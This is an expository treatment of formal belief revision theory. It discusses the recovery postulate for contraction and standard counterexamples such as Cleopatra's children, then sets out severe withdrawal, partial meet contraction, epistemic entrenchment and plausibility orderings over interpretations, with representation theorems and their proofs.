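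Schulte proves that, under mild assumptions about logic and double negation, a contraction function can be obtained from a revision function by the Harper identity if and only if it satisfies recovery. Schulte notes that one may take this as support for both principles, since people had proposed them on separate grounds. It also means that every objection to recovery is an objection to the Harper identity. Someone who rejects recovery can still define revisions from contractions, but can't use the Harper identity, the standard method, to define contractions from revisions.

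### The case for recovery

Many ordinary changes of mind conform to recovery. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* gives the example of someone who believes they have enough money for the movies, realises that they left their wallet at home, and then finds a twenty in their pocket. They can now draw the same conclusions from having the money as they did before. Schulte describes the intuition in terms of giving ¬φ a hearing. An agent who entertains the possibility that φ is false, and then finds that φ was right after all, should regain confidence in whatever they had called into doubt along with it.

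There is also an argument from economy, based on a result in Makinson's 1987 paper *On the status of the postulate of recovery in the logic of theory change*. Makinson called any operation that satisfies the basic postulates, with the possible exception of recovery, a withdrawal function. Two withdrawal functions are revision-equivalent if the Levi identity turns them into the same revision function. In *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, Rott and Pagnucco (1997) report Makinson's result that each class of revision-equivalent functions has a largest member, which for every φ keeps at least as much as any other member, and that only this largest member satisfies recovery.

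In the rain-and-hat example, K contains seven sentences that differ in content, apart from the tautology. The basic postulates other than recovery allow 96,768 ways of assigning results to the contractions by these seven sentences, each way being a withdrawal function. The Levi identity turns these into 189 revision functions, the same 189 that the basic revision postulates allow. Each revision function comes from 512 different withdrawal functions, of which one satisfies recovery and the other 511 give up more of K.

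Recovery preserves beliefs that would otherwise be lost, which settles the dispute in its favour if losing beliefs is always bad. Critics reply that some of those beliefs are not worth having.

### Cleopatra, George and the coin

According to Glaister's *Recovery Recovered* (2000), Levi and Sven Ove Hansson separately proposed the main counterexamples to recovery. Two of the counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have become standard.

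Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A knowledgeable friend then tells them that the book is a historical novel, so they give up the belief that she had a child (s ∨ d). Later they learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. It seems reasonable for them to accept only that she had a child.

Recovery does not allow this. The reader believed s, so after giving up s ∨ d they must keep the conditional (s ∨ d) → s, which means that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son. For the same reason, they must keep the conditional that if she had a child, she had a daughter. As soon as they learn that she had a child, they must therefore believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, as in the novel.

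If s and d are the only basic sentences, the initial belief set Cn(s ∧ d) leaves open only one interpretation. Recovery allows the reader to add only interpretations in which s ∨ d is false, and the only such interpretation is the one in which Cleopatra had no children. The result therefore has to be Cn(s ↔ d), so a reader who has just found out that their only source was fiction still believes that Cleopatra had either both a son and a daughter or neither.

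In the second case, an agent believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore also that he is a criminal. The agent then receives information that leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal. They must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer, because it implies that he is a criminal. But recovery requires them to keep the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". If they later learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they must conclude again that he is a mass murderer.

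Levi's example has the same structure. An agent believes that somebody tossed a coin and that it landed heads. They then give up the belief that anybody tossed it, and with it the belief that it landed heads. Recovery requires them to keep the belief "if somebody tossed the coin, it landed heads", so if they later learn that there was a toss, they must conclude that the coin landed heads. This is perhaps the clearest of the three cases, because tossing a fair coin is not evidence that it lands heads, whereas some background knowledge about George might connect petty crime with murder.

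In each story, the agent believed the conditional φ → ψ only because they believed ψ, which logically implies it. The conditional therefore entered the belief set by closure. Nobody told the reader that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son. Yet recovery requires the agent to keep the conditional after giving up ψ.

### Whether the stories add reasons

Makinson answered the critics in 1997, in *On the force of some apparent counterexamples to recovery*. He argued that the belief sets in the counterexamples are implicitly "clothed" with structure that records how the agent justifies their beliefs, and that recovery remains appropriate for "naked" belief sets, which lack this structure.

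A variant of the Cleopatra story supports this reply. Suppose that a second reader has the same belief set, Cn(s ∧ d), but knows from a trustworthy inscription that if Cleopatra had any children, she had both a son and a daughter. If this reader gives up the belief that she had a child and then learns that she did have one, they should conclude that she had both a son and a daughter, as recovery requires. The two readers start from the same belief set, give up the same sentence and add it back, but they should end up with different beliefs because their original beliefs came from different sources. A belief set does not record those sources, so a case that depends on them cannot show that recovery is wrong for belief sets as such.

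The reply protects recovery by narrowing what it applies to. Different contraction functions can separate the agent who saw Oscar's hat from the one who inferred it, but they cannot separate the two readers of the novel. When either reader contracts by s ∨ d, recovery allows only one result, Cn(s ↔ d). This suits the reader with the inscription, but no contraction function that satisfies recovery can give the right result for the first reader.

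Recovery is thus the first postulate on which the coherence and foundations approaches disagree. On the coherence approach, the reader may keep "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", since it conflicts with nothing else they believe. On the foundations approach, they must discard it, because their only reason for believing it was a statement in a novel. The reader can satisfy the other basic postulates whether they keep the conditional or drop it.

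Glaister defends recovery differently, by asking what the agent is giving up. People often name one belief when they mean to give up more, and the context of the conversation determines how much more. Glaister argues that identifying the beliefs correctly removes the conflict with recovery.

This could work for the novel, because the friend's remark counts against the book's whole account, s ∧ d, as much as against the claim that Cleopatra had a child. If the reader contracts by s ∧ d, they can add any of the three remaining interpretations without violating recovery. A reader with no other information about Cleopatra can sensibly add all three, which leaves them believing only tautologies. When they then learn s ∨ d, they believe that she had a child but have no opinion about its sex, which is the result the critics wanted. The same treatment works for George if the agent contracts by "George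 is a mass murderer" and regards his complete innocence as no less plausible than some smaller crime.

The weakness of this defence is that it doesn't settle what an agent should believe on giving up φ. The agent might expect the answer to be K ÷ φ, but on Glaister's account they must first work out which sentence to contract by, and the postulates give no guidance on that. Glaister accepts that applying the theory to particular cases is difficult and presents the argument as a reason to pay more attention to it.

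In a review of *Recovery recovered*, Makinson suggests that the two defences may have some common ground. When someone says they are discarding a belief, the context may indicate that they are also discarding all the beliefs that depend on it. But which beliefs depend on it is determined by the agent's reasons. If that is right, Glaister's account of context also relies on the structure of justification that a bare belief set lacks.

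Part of the disagreement may come from conflating two activities. Rott and Pagnucco observe that an agent may suspend a belief because they no longer have any confidence in it, or because they want to consider other possibilities. Suppose the reader still trusts the book, but sets aside the belief that Cleopatra had a child in order to discuss the matter fairly with someone who denies it. If the other person then concedes the point, the reader should again believe that she had a son and a daughter. Recovery suits this kind of contraction very well, and Schulte's talk of giving ¬φ a hearing suggests this kind. The counterexamples all involve the other kind, in which the agent has lost a source of information and should not rely on it later.

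### Contraction without recovery

A critic who drops recovery needs another condition to prevent unnecessary losses, since the remaining postulates permit an agent to give up everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a natural candidate called core-retainment, which allows the agent to give up a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to the fact that K implies φ. More exactly, if ψ is in K but not in K ÷ φ, then some belief set K′ contained in K must lack φ, while K′ + ψ contains it.

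Core-retainment implies recovery for belief sets, although it looks weaker and does not mention adding anything back. Suppose that an agent gives up φ → ψ when contracting by φ. By core-retainment, some K′ lacks φ but yields φ once the agent adds φ → ψ. Then K′ contains (φ → ψ) → φ. This sentence is equivalent to φ in classical logic, so K′ contains φ, which is a contradiction. A conditional with φ as its antecedent never helps to derive φ, so core-retainment never permits the agent to drop it. For example, "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" does not help to show that she had a child, so a reader who gives up the belief that she had a child must keep the conditional.

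The proof relies on closure, which puts φ → ψ into K. Recovery can fail for belief bases because they do not have to contain such conditionals.

Levi tried to avoid recovery by letting the agent choose from more sets. AGM contraction selects among the largest subsets of K that do not imply φ, and Levi also admitted some smaller ones. His candidates, which he called saturatable, are the belief sets inside K that lack φ and would settle every question in the language if ¬φ were added. When K is contracted by r, the four candidates are Cn(h), Cn(r ↔ h), Cn(r ∨ h) and Cn(h → r), and recovery excludes the last two. The agent selects the candidates with the greatest informational value and keeps what they have in common. A larger set never has less informational value than a smaller one, but the two can be equal, so an agent can sometimes give up a belief without losing informational value. For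 example, someone who sees no value in knowing that Cleopatra had a son if and only if she had a daughter can give up that belief.

In *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions*, Hansson and Olsson (1995) proved that Levi's method satisfies both supplementary postulates. They concluded that Levi had constructed a well-behaved contraction without recovery.

The best-known alternative is severe withdrawal, which Rott and Pagnucco developed in detail and which, they note, Levi advocated independently under the name "mild contraction". It uses epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of sentences by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. When an agent gives up φ, they keep exactly those beliefs that are more entrenched than φ:

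ψ ∈ K ÷ φ if and only if ψ ∈ K and φ < ψ (unless φ is a tautology, in which case nothing changes).

Rott and Pagnucco argue for this operation from a compromise on economy already present in AGM. An agent who always minimized loss would have to pick one of the largest remaining subsets of K, even when several were equally good. In AGM, the agent can instead treat those subsets equally and keep only what they share. Rott and Pagnucco want to apply the same idea throughout, so that an agent who makes room for one possibility should also make room for every possibility they consider at least as plausible.

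To stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, for example, the reader has to accept that she may have had none. If they think it at least as plausible that she had only a son, or only a daughter, as that she had no children, severe withdrawal requires them to accept those possibilities too. AGM contraction does not, because she had a child in both cases. After severe withdrawal, the reader has no opinion about her children, and learning that she had a child restores neither the belief that she had a son (s) nor the belief that she had a daughter (d).

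Severe withdrawal satisfies all the contraction postulates except recovery. Rott proved that applying the Levi identity to it gives the same revisions as applying the identity to the AGM contraction based on the same ranking. Gärdenfors concludes that anyone interested only in revision can use severe withdrawal, which has the simpler definition. The choice affects only agents who give up a belief without accepting its negation.

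Severe withdrawal has a serious drawback for those agents. It satisfies a condition called expulsiveness, which says that for any two sentences φ and ψ that are not tautologies, the agent either loses φ on giving up ψ or loses ψ on giving up φ. This follows from the definition, by which an agent who gives up one sentence keeps the other only if they rank it strictly above the one given up. The agent cannot rank φ and ψ each strictly above the other, so at least one of them is lost when the other is given up.

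The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She ought to be able to give up either belief and keep the other, and an AGM contraction function can allow this. Under severe withdrawal, however, she cannot give up at least one of the beliefs without losing the other too. Rott and Pagnucco accept that this is undesirable and call it "the bitter pill" that comes with their principles.

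Rott and Pagnucco also rule out a compromise between the two operations by proving that none can satisfy both recovery and the postulates for severe withdrawal, except on trivial belief sets. Giving up even more beliefs than severe withdrawal does makes matters worse. The smallest withdrawal function in each revision-equivalent class keeps only consequences of φ when the agent gives up φ. An agent has no good reason to keep only the beliefs that follow from the one they have come to doubt.

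The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it "still an open issue" how to construct a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy recovery. Hansson and Olsson reached a more favourable conclusion about Levi's method in 1995, but they judged it by the supplementary postulates. Severe withdrawal also satisfies those postulates, yet it makes the scholar's opinion about Shakespeare depend on her opinion about her car, or the other way round.

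## Choosing what to keep: remainders and epistemic entrenchment

An agent can use the contraction postulates to test a proposed way of giving up beliefs, but still has to find one. Theorists of belief change therefore both formulate postulates and construct explicit procedures, as Gärdenfors describes. A representation theorem connects the two by establishing that the operations satisfying certain postulates are exactly those that a certain procedure produces.

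Proving such a theorem means showing that the procedure always satisfies the postulates, which is usually the easier part, and that the procedure can produce every operation that satisfies them. The second part implies that an agent who obeys the postulates behaves as if they were following the procedure, even if they have no method in mind.

### Remainders

An agent who wants to give up φ at the smallest cost might look for the largest parts of K that do not imply φ. These are the remainders of K by φ. A set K′ is a remainder if it meets three conditions:

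- K′ ⊆ K.
- K′ does not imply φ.
- Every subset of K that properly includes K′ implies φ.

K ⊥ φ denotes the set of all remainders of K by φ. If φ is not in K, the only remainder is K itself. If φ is a tautology, there are no remainders, because every set implies φ. In all other cases there is at least one remainder, although the proof for infinite languages needs compactness.

In the rain-and-hat example, the two remainders of K = Cn(r ∧ h) by r are Cn(h) and Cn(r ↔ h). Cn(h) is a remainder because adding any of the four sentences of K that it lacks (r, r ∧ h, r ↔ h and h → r) would bring back r. Cn(r ∨ h) is not a remainder, since the agent could add h to it and still not believe r.

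When φ is in K and the language is finite, each remainder of K by φ is true in every interpretation where K is true, plus exactly one where φ is false. K therefore has one remainder by φ for each interpretation in which φ is false. Of the two remainders by r, Cn(h) adds the dry day with the hat, and Cn(r ↔ h) adds the dry day without it. The sentence r ∧ h is false in three interpretations, so K has three remainders by r ∧ h, namely Cn(r), Cn(h) and Cn(r ↔ h).

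### Keeping one remainder, or only what all of them share

In maxichoice contraction, the agent picks one remainder and keeps all of it, which seems right if losing beliefs is bad. This method satisfies the six basic postulates. Alchourrón and Makinson studied it before the joint paper, and in 1982 they proved a result that makes it unusable for most purposes.

An agent believes that it is raining (r) and has no opinion about h, a claim about Oscar's hat, so K = Cn(r). The remainders by r are Cn(r ∨ h) and Cn(h → r). The agent then sees that the street is dry and revises by ¬r. Under the Levi identity, they first give up r and then add ¬r. Maxichoice contraction keeps just one of the remainders, so the result is either Cn(¬r ∧ h) or Cn(¬r ∧ ¬h). Either way, the agent now has a firm opinion about Oscar's hat, although they learned only about the weather.

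The same thing happens with every question the language can express. Let φ be any belief in K, K′ a remainder of K by φ, and ψ any sentence. K contains both φ ∨ ψ and φ ∨ ¬ψ, because φ implies them. If K′ lacks φ ∨ ψ, then adding it to K′ would yield φ, so K′ implies (φ ∨ ψ) → φ, which is equivalent to φ ∨ ¬ψ. K′ therefore contains at least one of the two disjunctions. Once the agent adds ¬φ, either ψ or ¬ψ follows, so correcting a single mistaken belief this way leaves the agent with an opinion on every question.

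Full meet contraction goes to the other extreme and keeps only the sentences that belong to every remainder. When the agent with K = Cn(r ∧ h) gives up r, this leaves Cn(r → h), and adding ¬r then gives Cn(¬r). That is tolerable here, since the agent only suspends judgement about the hat. But if K also contained the belief that Paris is in France, the agent who sees the dry street would lose that belief too, because full meet revision by any input that contradicts K leaves only the consequences of the input.

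To see why, take a belief ψ that does not follow from ¬φ. The conditional ψ → φ belongs to K and does not imply φ on its own, so some remainder contains it. That remainder cannot also contain ψ, because the two together imply φ, so ψ is not in the intersection. The intersection therefore contains only beliefs that follow from ¬φ, which the agent would have gained anyway by adding ¬φ.

Both arguments use sentences such as φ ∨ ψ and ψ → φ, which might be in K only because φ is in K and K is logically closed. An agent who listed a few separate opinions would not normally include such sentences.

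### Partial meet contraction

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, adopted a construction that covers everything between the extremes. A selection function γ picks out the remainders most worth keeping. It must pick at least one if there are any, and if there are none it returns {K}. The agent keeps whatever the selected remainders have in common:

K ÷ φ = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ φ)

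This is partial meet contraction. An agent giving up r can select Cn(h), select Cn(r ↔ h), or select both and end up with Cn(r → h). These are the same three results that recovery allows, because an operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. This equivalence is the first of the 1985 representation theorems.

Of the 189 partial meet contractions for K = Cn(r ∧ h), 24 are maxichoice and one is full meet.

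That partial meet contraction satisfies the postulates is mostly a matter of checking:

- Closure holds because every remainder of a belief set is logically closed, and so is any intersection of closed sets.
- Inclusion holds because every remainder lies inside K.
- Vacuity holds because K is its own only remainder when φ is not in K.
- Success holds because no remainder contains φ, and the agent selects at least one.
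- Extensionality holds because equivalent sentences have the same remainders, and so the same selection.
- Recovery holds because every remainder contains φ → ψ for each ψ in K. If a remainder lacked this conditional, adding it would yield φ, which the proof about core-retainment showed to be impossible.

To prove the converse, we take any operation ÷ that satisfies the six postulates and construct a selection function that generates it. The function selects every remainder of K by φ that includes K ÷ φ. At least one exists because, by the success postulate, K ÷ φ does not contain φ, so we can add sentences from K until any further addition would imply φ. Every sentence in K ÷ φ belongs to all the selected remainders. We still have to show that no other sentence does.

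Suppose φ and ψ are in K but ψ is not in K ÷ φ. Recovery puts φ → ψ into K ÷ φ. Now add ψ → φ to K ÷ φ. If the result implied φ, then K ÷ φ would contain (ψ → φ) → φ, which is equivalent to φ ∨ ψ. But φ ∨ ψ and φ → ψ together imply ψ, which is not in K ÷ φ. So the enlarged set does not imply φ, and some remainder includes it. This remainder includes K ÷ φ, so it is among those selected. It contains ψ → φ and lacks φ, so it also lacks ψ. The intersection of the selected remainders therefore lacks ψ, just as K ÷ φ does.

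In the two cases left over, φ is a tautology or lies outside K, and both the operation and the construction return K.

Fouillard, Taha, Boulanger and colleagues (2026) checked the 1985 theorems in Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs. Their *Belief Revision Theory*, a separate work from Lin's of the same title, also identifies the assumptions each postulate needs. Closure, inclusion, vacuity and extensionality hold for partial meet contraction under any consequence operation that satisfies inclusion, monotony and iteration. The proofs of success and recovery also assume compactness and the classical connectives.

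### Selecting by a ranking

Nothing so far requires the agent to choose consistently from one contraction to the next. The agent could prefer Cn(h) to Cn(r ↔ h) when giving up r, but select only Cn(r ↔ h) when giving up r ∧ h, although Cn(h) is available both times. An agent can avoid this by comparing remainders with a single relation ≤ and always selecting those at least as good as every other candidate. If ≤ is also transitive, the contraction is transitively relational. The second theorem of 1985 is that these contractions are exactly the ones that satisfy all eight postulates.

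One direction follows quickly from the fact that, if φ and ψ are both in K, the remainders by φ ∧ ψ are the remainders by φ together with the remainders by ψ.

Conjunctive overlap then holds because any remainder that is best in the combined collection is also best among the remainders by φ or among those by ψ. A belief that survives both separate contractions is in every best remainder of either kind, so it is in every best remainder of the combined collection and survives the joint contraction.

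For conjunctive inclusion, suppose the agent loses φ when giving up φ ∧ ψ. Then some selected remainder B lacks φ, and B is also a remainder by φ. Let C be any remainder the agent would select when giving up φ alone. C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as everything in the combined collection. By transitivity, C is also at least as good as everything in that collection, so the agent selects C when giving up φ ∧ ψ. Every belief that survives giving up φ ∧ ψ is therefore in every such C, and so survives giving up φ.

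The proof in the other direction must derive a relation from the agent's choices. Roughly, one remainder counts as at least as good as a second if the agent selects the first on some occasion, and also selects the first whenever both are available and it selects the second.

Only conjunctive inclusion needed transitivity, so the disagreement over the three composers is about transitivity. The agent there would rather change their mind about Bizet than about both Bizet and Satie, but cannot rank either option against changing their mind about Verdi. They still select by a relation if "at least as good" holds in both directions wherever they have no preference. This relation is not transitive, because changing Bizet and Satie is at least as good as changing Verdi, and changing Verdi is at least as good as changing Bizet, but changing Bizet and Satie is worse than changing Bizet alone. A transitive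 relation would treat options the agent cannot rank as equally good, which this agent does not.

### Ranking sentences instead

Gärdenfors considers remainders impractical because working out what they contain takes too much work. With twenty independent basic sentences, an agent who gives up one of them must choose among 524,288 remainders, each a logically closed set. In 1988 he and Makinson published an alternative based on epistemic entrenchment, the ranking that severe withdrawal also uses. φ ≤ ψ means that ψ is at least as entrenched as φ, and φ < ψ means that ψ is strictly more entrenched.

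Gärdenfors uses entrenchment to mean how much a belief matters for planning, research and reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a law of nature, which an agent should generally keep over a single factual statement because the law explains more. Entrenchment differs from probability, which could not distinguish between beliefs in K because the agent accepts all of them as certain.

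| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ |
| Dominance | If φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ |
| Conjunctiveness | φ ≤ φ ∧ ψ or ψ ≤ φ ∧ ψ |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then φ ∉ K if and only if φ ≤ ψ for every ψ |
| Maximality | If ψ ≤ φ for every ψ, then φ is a tautology |

Transitivity makes the comparisons a ranking. Closure justifies dominance. If φ implies ψ, an agent who gives up ψ must also give up φ, but can give up φ and keep ψ, so giving up φ is the smaller change. So although the law "All European swans are white" may outrank the report that the bird in the trap is a swan, it can never outrank one of its own instances.

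The argument for conjunctiveness is that an agent can give up φ ∧ ψ only by giving up φ or giving up ψ, so the conjunction must be at least as entrenched as one of them. By dominance, the conjunction is no more entrenched than either conjunct. Together the two postulates give φ ∧ ψ the same rank as its less entrenched conjunct. Probabilities don't follow this rule, since two independent sentences that each have probability 0.9 have a conjunction with probability 0.81.

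Minimality puts sentences the agent does not believe at the bottom of the ranking, and maximality puts only tautologies at the top, so the agent can give up any other belief.

Transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness also imply that the agent can compare any two sentences φ and ψ. By conjunctiveness, either φ ≤ φ ∧ ψ or ψ ≤ φ ∧ ψ. In the first case, φ ∧ ψ ≤ ψ by dominance, so φ ≤ ψ by transitivity. In the second, ψ ≤ φ by the same reasoning. This is a demanding requirement, because even someone who has never compared their beliefs about the weather with their beliefs about who wrote *The Tempest* must rank them, if only as equals. The agent in the composers example would again fail to meet it.

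### The contraction rule

When an agent gives up φ, the ranking determines what stays:

ψ ∈ K ÷ φ if and only if ψ ∈ K and φ < φ ∨ ψ (unless φ is a tautology, in which case nothing changes).

The disjunction is surprising because the agent could simply compare φ with ψ, as in severe withdrawal. An example from Rott's *Just Because*, adapted here to the rain-and-hat case, shows what the disjunction achieves. Suppose the agent saw the rain through the window and heard about Oscar's hat from a neighbour. The two beliefs are independent, and the agent trusts their own eyes more than the neighbour, so h < r. If they now find that they were looking at a lawn sprinkler, they should stop believing r but keep believing h.

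A suitable ranking, from least to most entrenched, is this:

| Level | Sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | everything outside K |
| 1 | r → h, h, r ↔ h, r ∧ h |
| 2 | h → r, r |
| 3 | r ∨ h |
| 4 | tautologies |

The agent only has to decide how to rank r → h, h → r and r ∨ h. Every other belief in the table, apart from the tautologies, is equivalent to a conjunction of some of these three and has the same rank as its lowest-ranked conjunct. K therefore has 13 entrenchment rankings, which is also the number of contraction functions that satisfy all eight postulates.

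Now the agent gives up r, which is at level 2. The belief h stays, because r ∨ h is at level 3. The belief r ↔ h goes, because r ∨ (r ↔ h) is equivalent to h → r, which is only at level 2. The result is Cn(h), as it should be. Under severe withdrawal, h goes too because it is lower than r, so the agent is left with Cn(r ∨ h) and loses the neighbour's report because of a sprinkler.

Ranking r ∨ h above r is reasonable here because both sources support the disjunction. Rott warns against generally ranking beliefs by counting their supports. By that method, r ∨ h would score two, r and h one each, and r ∧ h zero, since neither source alone supports it. But conjunctiveness requires r ∧ h to rank equally with r or with h.

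### Where the disjunction comes from

The rule also has a general derivation, which begins with how to read a ranking off an agent's behaviour. To find out which of φ and ψ is more entrenched, make the agent give up φ ∧ ψ and see what goes:

φ ≤ ψ if and only if φ ∉ K ÷ (φ ∧ ψ), or φ ∧ ψ is a tautology.

We can apply this test to φ and φ ∨ ψ, where φ is not a tautology. Their conjunction is equivalent to φ, so by this test φ ∨ ψ is strictly more entrenched than φ exactly when the agent still believes φ ∨ ψ after giving up φ.

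By recovery, the agent keeps φ → ψ if ψ is in K. Since φ ∨ ψ and φ → ψ are together equivalent to ψ, the agent then keeps ψ exactly when they keep φ ∨ ψ. The rule's comparison therefore determines whether ψ stays.

Rott and Pagnucco call Gärdenfors and Makinson's motivation for the rule "rather hard to understand" and note that it depends on recovery. This dependence shows in the sprinkler case, where r → h survives the loss of r, although it is at level 1, below r, because r ∨ (r → h) is a tautology. For the same reason, the reader of the novel keeps "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", however little they value it. The comparison that preserves the neighbour's report about the hat also preserves this conditional. Critics of recovery who switch to the direct comparison remove the conditional but can lose the report too.

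Gärdenfors and Makinson proved in 1988 that the rule and the test are inverses. The rule turns any ranking that satisfies the five entrenchment postulates into a contraction function that satisfies all eight contraction postulates, and the test recovers the original ranking from that function. The test also turns any contraction function that satisfies all eight into a ranking that satisfies the five, and the rule recovers the original function from that ranking. Entrenchment-based contraction and transitively relational partial meet contraction are therefore the same class of operations.

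Because the theorem lets us derive a contraction function from an entrenchment ranking and a ranking from a contraction function, it leaves open whether an agent gives up a belief because it is weakly entrenched, or whether "weakly entrenched" just describes what the agent would give up. Anyone who wants the ranking to guide belief change, and not merely record it, must base it on something else, such as the explanatory power of laws or the reliability of witnesses.

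The ranking also applies to only one belief set. After the change in the sprinkler example, the agent's belief set is Cn(h), and h → r drops from level 2 to the bottom by minimality because the agent no longer believes it. The five postulates do not determine how the remaining beliefs should now be ranked, so the agent needs a new ranking before the next change.

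## Revision as choice among ordered interpretations

Instead of ranking sentences by entrenchment, an agent can rank the situations they describe by plausibility. In the rain-and-hat example, this means ranking four interpretations instead of sixteen sentences. After learning φ, the agent believes exactly what is true in all the most plausible interpretations in which φ is true.

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, arranged the interpretations in spheres. The innermost sphere contains the interpretations that make all of K true. Each larger sphere adds interpretations that the agent finds less plausible, and the largest contains every interpretation. An agent who learns φ takes the smallest sphere that contains an interpretation in which φ is true, and believes whatever holds in all the φ-interpretations of that sphere. David Lewis had used a similar arrangement in 1973 to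 explain counterfactual conditionals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Grove's interpretations are maximal consistent sets of sentences, so using them does not require believing in possible worlds, which Gärdenfors was reluctant to do.

In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon replaced the spheres with an ordering, in which ω ≤ ω′ means that the interpretation ω is at least as plausible as ω′. An ordering is faithful to K if it meets three conditions:

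- Any two interpretations are comparable: ω ≤ ω′ or ω′ ≤ ω.
- The ordering is transitive: if ω ≤ ω′ and ω′ ≤ ω″, then ω ≤ ω″.
- If K is consistent, the most plausible interpretations are exactly those that make all of K true.

Two interpretations can tie in the ordering. In a finite language, spheres and orderings can each be defined from the other. Each sphere contains every interpretation up to some rank, and ω ≤ ω′ holds when every sphere that contains ω′ also contains ω.

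Let [φ] be the set of interpretations in which φ is true, [K] the set of those that make all of K true, and min([φ]) the set of the most plausible members of [φ]. The rule for revision is then:

[K * φ] = min([φ])

### Ranking rain and hat

Suppose the agent with K = Cn(r ∧ h) ranks the four interpretations like this:

| Rank | Interpretation | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r, h | rain, hat on |
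| 1 | ¬r, ¬h | dry, hat off |
| 2 | ¬r, h | dry, hat on |
| 3 | r, ¬h | rain, hat off |

This ranking suits someone who thinks Oscar dresses for the weather. When they see that it is not raining, two interpretations remain, at ranks 1 and 2. They select the one at rank 1, so K * ¬r is Cn(¬r ∧ ¬h), and they conclude that Oscar is not wearing his hat. If they merely stop believing that it is raining, they keep the interpretation at rank 0 and add the one at rank 1. This gives K ÷ r = Cn(r ↔ h), so they no longer believe h.

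Swapping ranks 1 and 2 puts "dry, hat on" directly after the agent's actual beliefs. Then K * ¬r is Cn(¬r ∧ h) and K ÷ r is Cn(h), so the agent keeps the belief about the hat in both cases. If the two interpretations tie at rank 1, K * ¬r is Cn(¬r) and K ÷ r is Cn(r → h).

Recovery allows only these three ways of giving up r. The swapped ranking would suit the agent who saw Oscar in his hat, and the tie would suit the one who inferred the hat from the rain. But the ordering does not record these reasons. Someone who has never seen Oscar but knows that he wears his hat in most weather could also have the swapped ranking.

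### The theorem and its proof

Katsuno and Mendelzon worked with single sentences, since in a finite language every belief set is equivalent to one, and condensed the eight postulates into six. For belief sets, Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, gives their theorem in this form:

A revision function satisfies all eight postulates if and only if, for every belief set K, there is an ordering faithful to K such that [K * φ] = min([φ]) for every sentence φ.

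We start with an ordering and check the postulates. A larger set of interpretations corresponds to a smaller belief set, so an inclusion between belief sets is reversed between their sets of interpretations.

- Closure holds because the sentences true throughout a set of interpretations always form a belief set.
- Success holds because min([φ]) lies inside [φ].
- Consistency holds because a non-empty finite set always has a most plausible member.
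- Extensionality holds because equivalent sentences are true in the same interpretations.
- Inclusion and vacuity hold because, if φ is true anywhere in [K], those interpretations are at the bottom of the ordering. Then min([φ]) is the part of [K] in which φ is true, which is what expansion gives. If φ is true nowhere in [K], inclusion is trivial and vacuity does not apply.

The supplementary postulates constrain revision only when ψ is true in some interpretation in min([φ]). Otherwise, superexpansion holds trivially and subexpansion does not apply.

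Every interpretation in min([φ]) that makes ψ true is at least as plausible as everything in [φ], and so as everything in its subset [φ ∧ ψ]. It therefore belongs to min([φ ∧ ψ]), which proves superexpansion. Subexpansion assumes that some interpretation ω in min([φ]) makes ψ true. Any ω′ in min([φ ∧ ψ]) is then at least as plausible as ω, which is at least as plausible as everything in [φ]. By transitivity, ω′ is also at least as plausible as everything in [φ], so it belongs to min([φ]).

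In the other direction, we start from a revision function that satisfies the postulates and construct an ordering. For any two interpretations ω and ω′, a finite language has a sentence that is true in just those two. Call it pair(ω, ω′). We define:

ω ≤ ω′ if and only if ω ∈ [K] or ω ∈ [K * pair(ω, ω′)]

In effect, we tell the agent that one of the two situations obtains and see whether they leave ω open.

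**Comparability.** By success and consistency, the agent leaves open at least one of the two, so ω ≤ ω′ or ω′ ≤ ω.

To show that the ordering is faithful, suppose ω is in [K]. Then ω ≤ ω′ for every ω′ by definition. If ω′ is not in [K], then ω is the only model of pair(ω, ω′) in [K]. By inclusion and vacuity, revising K by pair(ω, ω′) leaves only ω open, so ω is strictly more plausible than ω′.

**Transitivity.** Suppose ω₁ ≤ ω₂ and ω₂ ≤ ω₃. If ω₁ is in [K], then ω₁ ≤ ω₃ follows immediately. If ω₁ is not in [K], faithfulness implies that ω₂ and ω₃ are not in [K] either. We can also assume the three are distinct, since otherwise there is nothing to prove.

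Let T be the set of interpretations that the agent leaves open on learning that one of the three obtains. T is not empty. Suppose it lacks ω₁:

- If T contains ω₂, subexpansion implies that the agent also rules out ω₁ on learning pair(ω₁, ω₂). This contradicts ω₁ ≤ ω₂.
- If T lacks ω₂ as well, it contains only ω₃. Subexpansion then implies that the agent rules out ω₂ on learning pair(ω₂, ω₃), which contradicts ω₂ ≤ ω₃.

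So T contains ω₁. By superexpansion, the agent then leaves ω₁ open on learning pair(ω₁, ω₃), and therefore ω₁ ≤ ω₃.

We still have to show that the ordering agrees with the revision function, meaning that [K * φ] = min([φ]). If φ is contradictory, both sets are empty, so assume φ is consistent. Let ω be in [K * φ] and let ω′ be any interpretation in [φ]. By superexpansion, ω is in [K * pair(ω, ω′)], so ω ≤ ω′. Hence ω is in min([φ]).

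Conversely, let ω be in min([φ]). If ω is in [K], then it is in [K * φ] by vacuity and inclusion. Otherwise, choose any ω′ in [K * φ]. Since ω ≤ ω′, ω is in [K * pair(ω, ω′)], and so in [K * φ] by subexpansion.

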